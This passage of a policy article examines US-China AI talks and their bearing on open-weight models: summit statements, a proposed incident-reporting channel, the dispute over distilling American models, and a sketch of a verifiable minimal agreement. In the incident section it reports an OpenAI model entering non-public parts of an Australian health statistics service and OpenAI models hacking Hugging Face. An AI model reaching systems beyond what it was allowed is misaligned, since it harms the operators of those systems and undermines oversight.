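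The two governments differ more on misuse, the subject that matters most for open weights. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the two presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). But in the joint points they published, the two governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits, so an American official could deny that the United States had promised to prevent misuse. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

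### From September to Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is the part of the plan that could affect open-weight models most. But Bessent was describing American expectations, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

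Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. APEC's digital ministers had endorsed "trusted" open-source approaches in Chengdu four months earlier, but the reported results of the presidents' meeting were not about open-source AI. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

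Bessent was less friendly in other remarks that day, saying a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, citing Reuters). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Neither a lead in closed models nor tighter chip controls would stop anyone from downloading the Chinese models he was worried about.

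Neither government has announced a separate November session of the dialogue or a common position on open weights. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts who spoke to ABC after the September summit doubted that substantial cooperation would come soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

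### Does shared incident reporting exist?

The United States and China have agreed to share reports of serious AI incidents, but they have not shown that a working system exists. EconoTimes reported that neither government has publicly defined an incident, said who would staff the channel or explained what a government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War and warned that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The OECD also collects AI incidents, but it relies on news reports and so misses many that journalists don't hear about.

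Bessent described a channel through which each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This suits closed models. For example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company could report the incident because it was running the model.

When someone misuses an open-weight model, the victim's country usually learns of it first. If criminals used an altered copy of GLM-5.3 to shut down a water company in Ohio, Z.ai could not see the copy, so neither it nor Beijing would have anything to report. American investigators would know about the attack, but they would first have to work out which model the criminals used. Z.ai could then offer technical help. It knows the original model well and might be able to say which kinds of flaw the model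 exploits best, so that other water companies can repair them. An incident channel for open weights therefore has to let the victim's country send the first alert, and the alert should include enough detail for defenders to act on.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer and that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them to respond. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. A channel that treated every Chinese open model mainly as a source of incidents would not account for this defensive use.

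### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a very large number of questions and collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards wrong answers where a computer can check them, then fine-tunes the student to produce answers like those that remain. The student gains some of the teacher's ability for much less than that ability cost to develop. Companies routinely distil their own models, and DeepSeek published several small models that it had distilled from R1. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models. This is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build rival models.

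On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's known position dates from talks in July, before the accusation, when its officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published in November. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

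The Chinese reply is true but incomplete, because a standard technique can still break a contract. The American explanation may also be overstated. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did comparatively badly at exploits. That would make sense if American closed models refuse to write exploits, because K3 would then have had no examples from them to copy. But Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did far better than K3 on the company's own exploit test, so if distillation had been holding K3 back, Moonshot found another way to teach the skill within months.

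The first AI dialogue still took place about two weeks after the accusations, and the agreement on an incident channel followed within days. But the accusations make some kinds of cooperation harder. A safety test of a closed model involves sending it thousands of difficult questions and keeping the answers, which is also how distillation works. An American laboratory therefore has a commercial reason to refuse Chinese testers, as well as a political one. Open-weight models don't raise this problem, because the developer has already released everything a tester could take from a downloaded copy.

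Researchers want developers to document what they filtered out of their training data. But a Chinese company accused of distillation has good reason to keep its data secret, since an honest account could be used as evidence for sanctions. If the two governments want such documentation, they will probably have to let a developer describe its filter for weapons-related material without revealing where the rest of its data came from.

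### What a minimal agreement could contain

Amodei proposed a sequence to the Security Council in September: begin with small promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, then a global alert system. For open weights, verification can begin sooner because the models are public. A minimal agreement between the United States and China might have five parts:

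| Promise | How the other side could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Both run the same tests on published models and exchange results | Repeat the test on identical files | Whether a better attack would reveal more |
| Each has its strongest open models tested under harmful fine-tuning before release | Compare a sealed report with its own test after release | How hard the first testers tried |
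| Developers give notice before publishing a model that exceeds every downloadable one in a dangerous skill | Compare the date of the notice with the date of publication | Whether defenders used the time |
| Each sends prompt alerts about serious incidents, including attacks with the other's models | Hold drills, and ask about incidents that later become public | Incidents that nobody discovers |
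| Neither allows publication of weights above an agreed danger threshold | Watch for releases and test them | Who is behind an anonymous upload or a leak |

The sealed report partly solves the problem of timing. The Chinese government is unlikely to let American testers examine a Chinese model while its weights are still private, and the US government would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese testers. A Chinese laboratory could instead test the model itself and give the US government a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, a short string of characters computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. After publishing the weights, the laboratory hands over the full report. American testers confirm that it matches the fingerprint, download the model and repeat the tests. If the report missed an obvious danger, they will find out. By then the weights are already public,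 but a laboratory that knows rivals will repeat its tests has a strong reason to test its next model properly.

The other side cannot verify a sealed report on a model that is never published, because it cannot repeat the test. American laboratories that keep their best models closed would therefore face less scrutiny. Washington could offer something in return, such as letting Chinese testers examine a closed model under supervision, but the distillation dispute makes that unlikely soon. It could also apply the same rules to American open models such as Ergo, so that Beijing would see at least some American companies bound by them.

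Advance notice that a model's weights will be published is easy to verify and would not give either side control over the other's companies. Both sides would need to measure the trigger for notice in the same way. For example, notice could be required when a model outperforms the best downloadable model by a set margin in a simulated network attack. Developers would object that advance notice helps competitors, but they could disclose only the name of the dangerous skill and the planned release date, with no details of how the model works.

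A limit on publication is the hardest promise to obtain but one of the easiest to monitor. Nuclear weapons inspectors have to look for things a country hides, but a government that allows a forbidden release can't hide it, because a release only matters if people can find and download the model. The other side can then test whether the model crosses the threshold. Chance would still cause disputes over models near the threshold. If two institutes each make 100 attempts with a model that succeeds half the time, their results can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points, so the governments should treat only results clearly above the threshold as violations.

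Detecting a violation would not bring the weights back, so a promise not to release them would have to work by deterrence. The two governments would need to agree in advance on the penalties for a breach, such as suspending the exchange of test results or barring the developer from the other country's market. They would also need a rule for leaks, since a thief might release weights that a government had in good faith forbidden its developers to release. The agreement would not bind companies in other countries, such as France's Mistral.

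The United States and China could realistically start with common tests and incident alerts, because Bessent has said he expects exchanges on testing and both governments have accepted an incident channel in principle. A ban on certain releases is much further off while Washington rejects anything that resembles global governance and Beijing depends on open models to spread its technology. A working group could still run the testing in the first row of the table on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo without a treaty, since both models' weights are already public.
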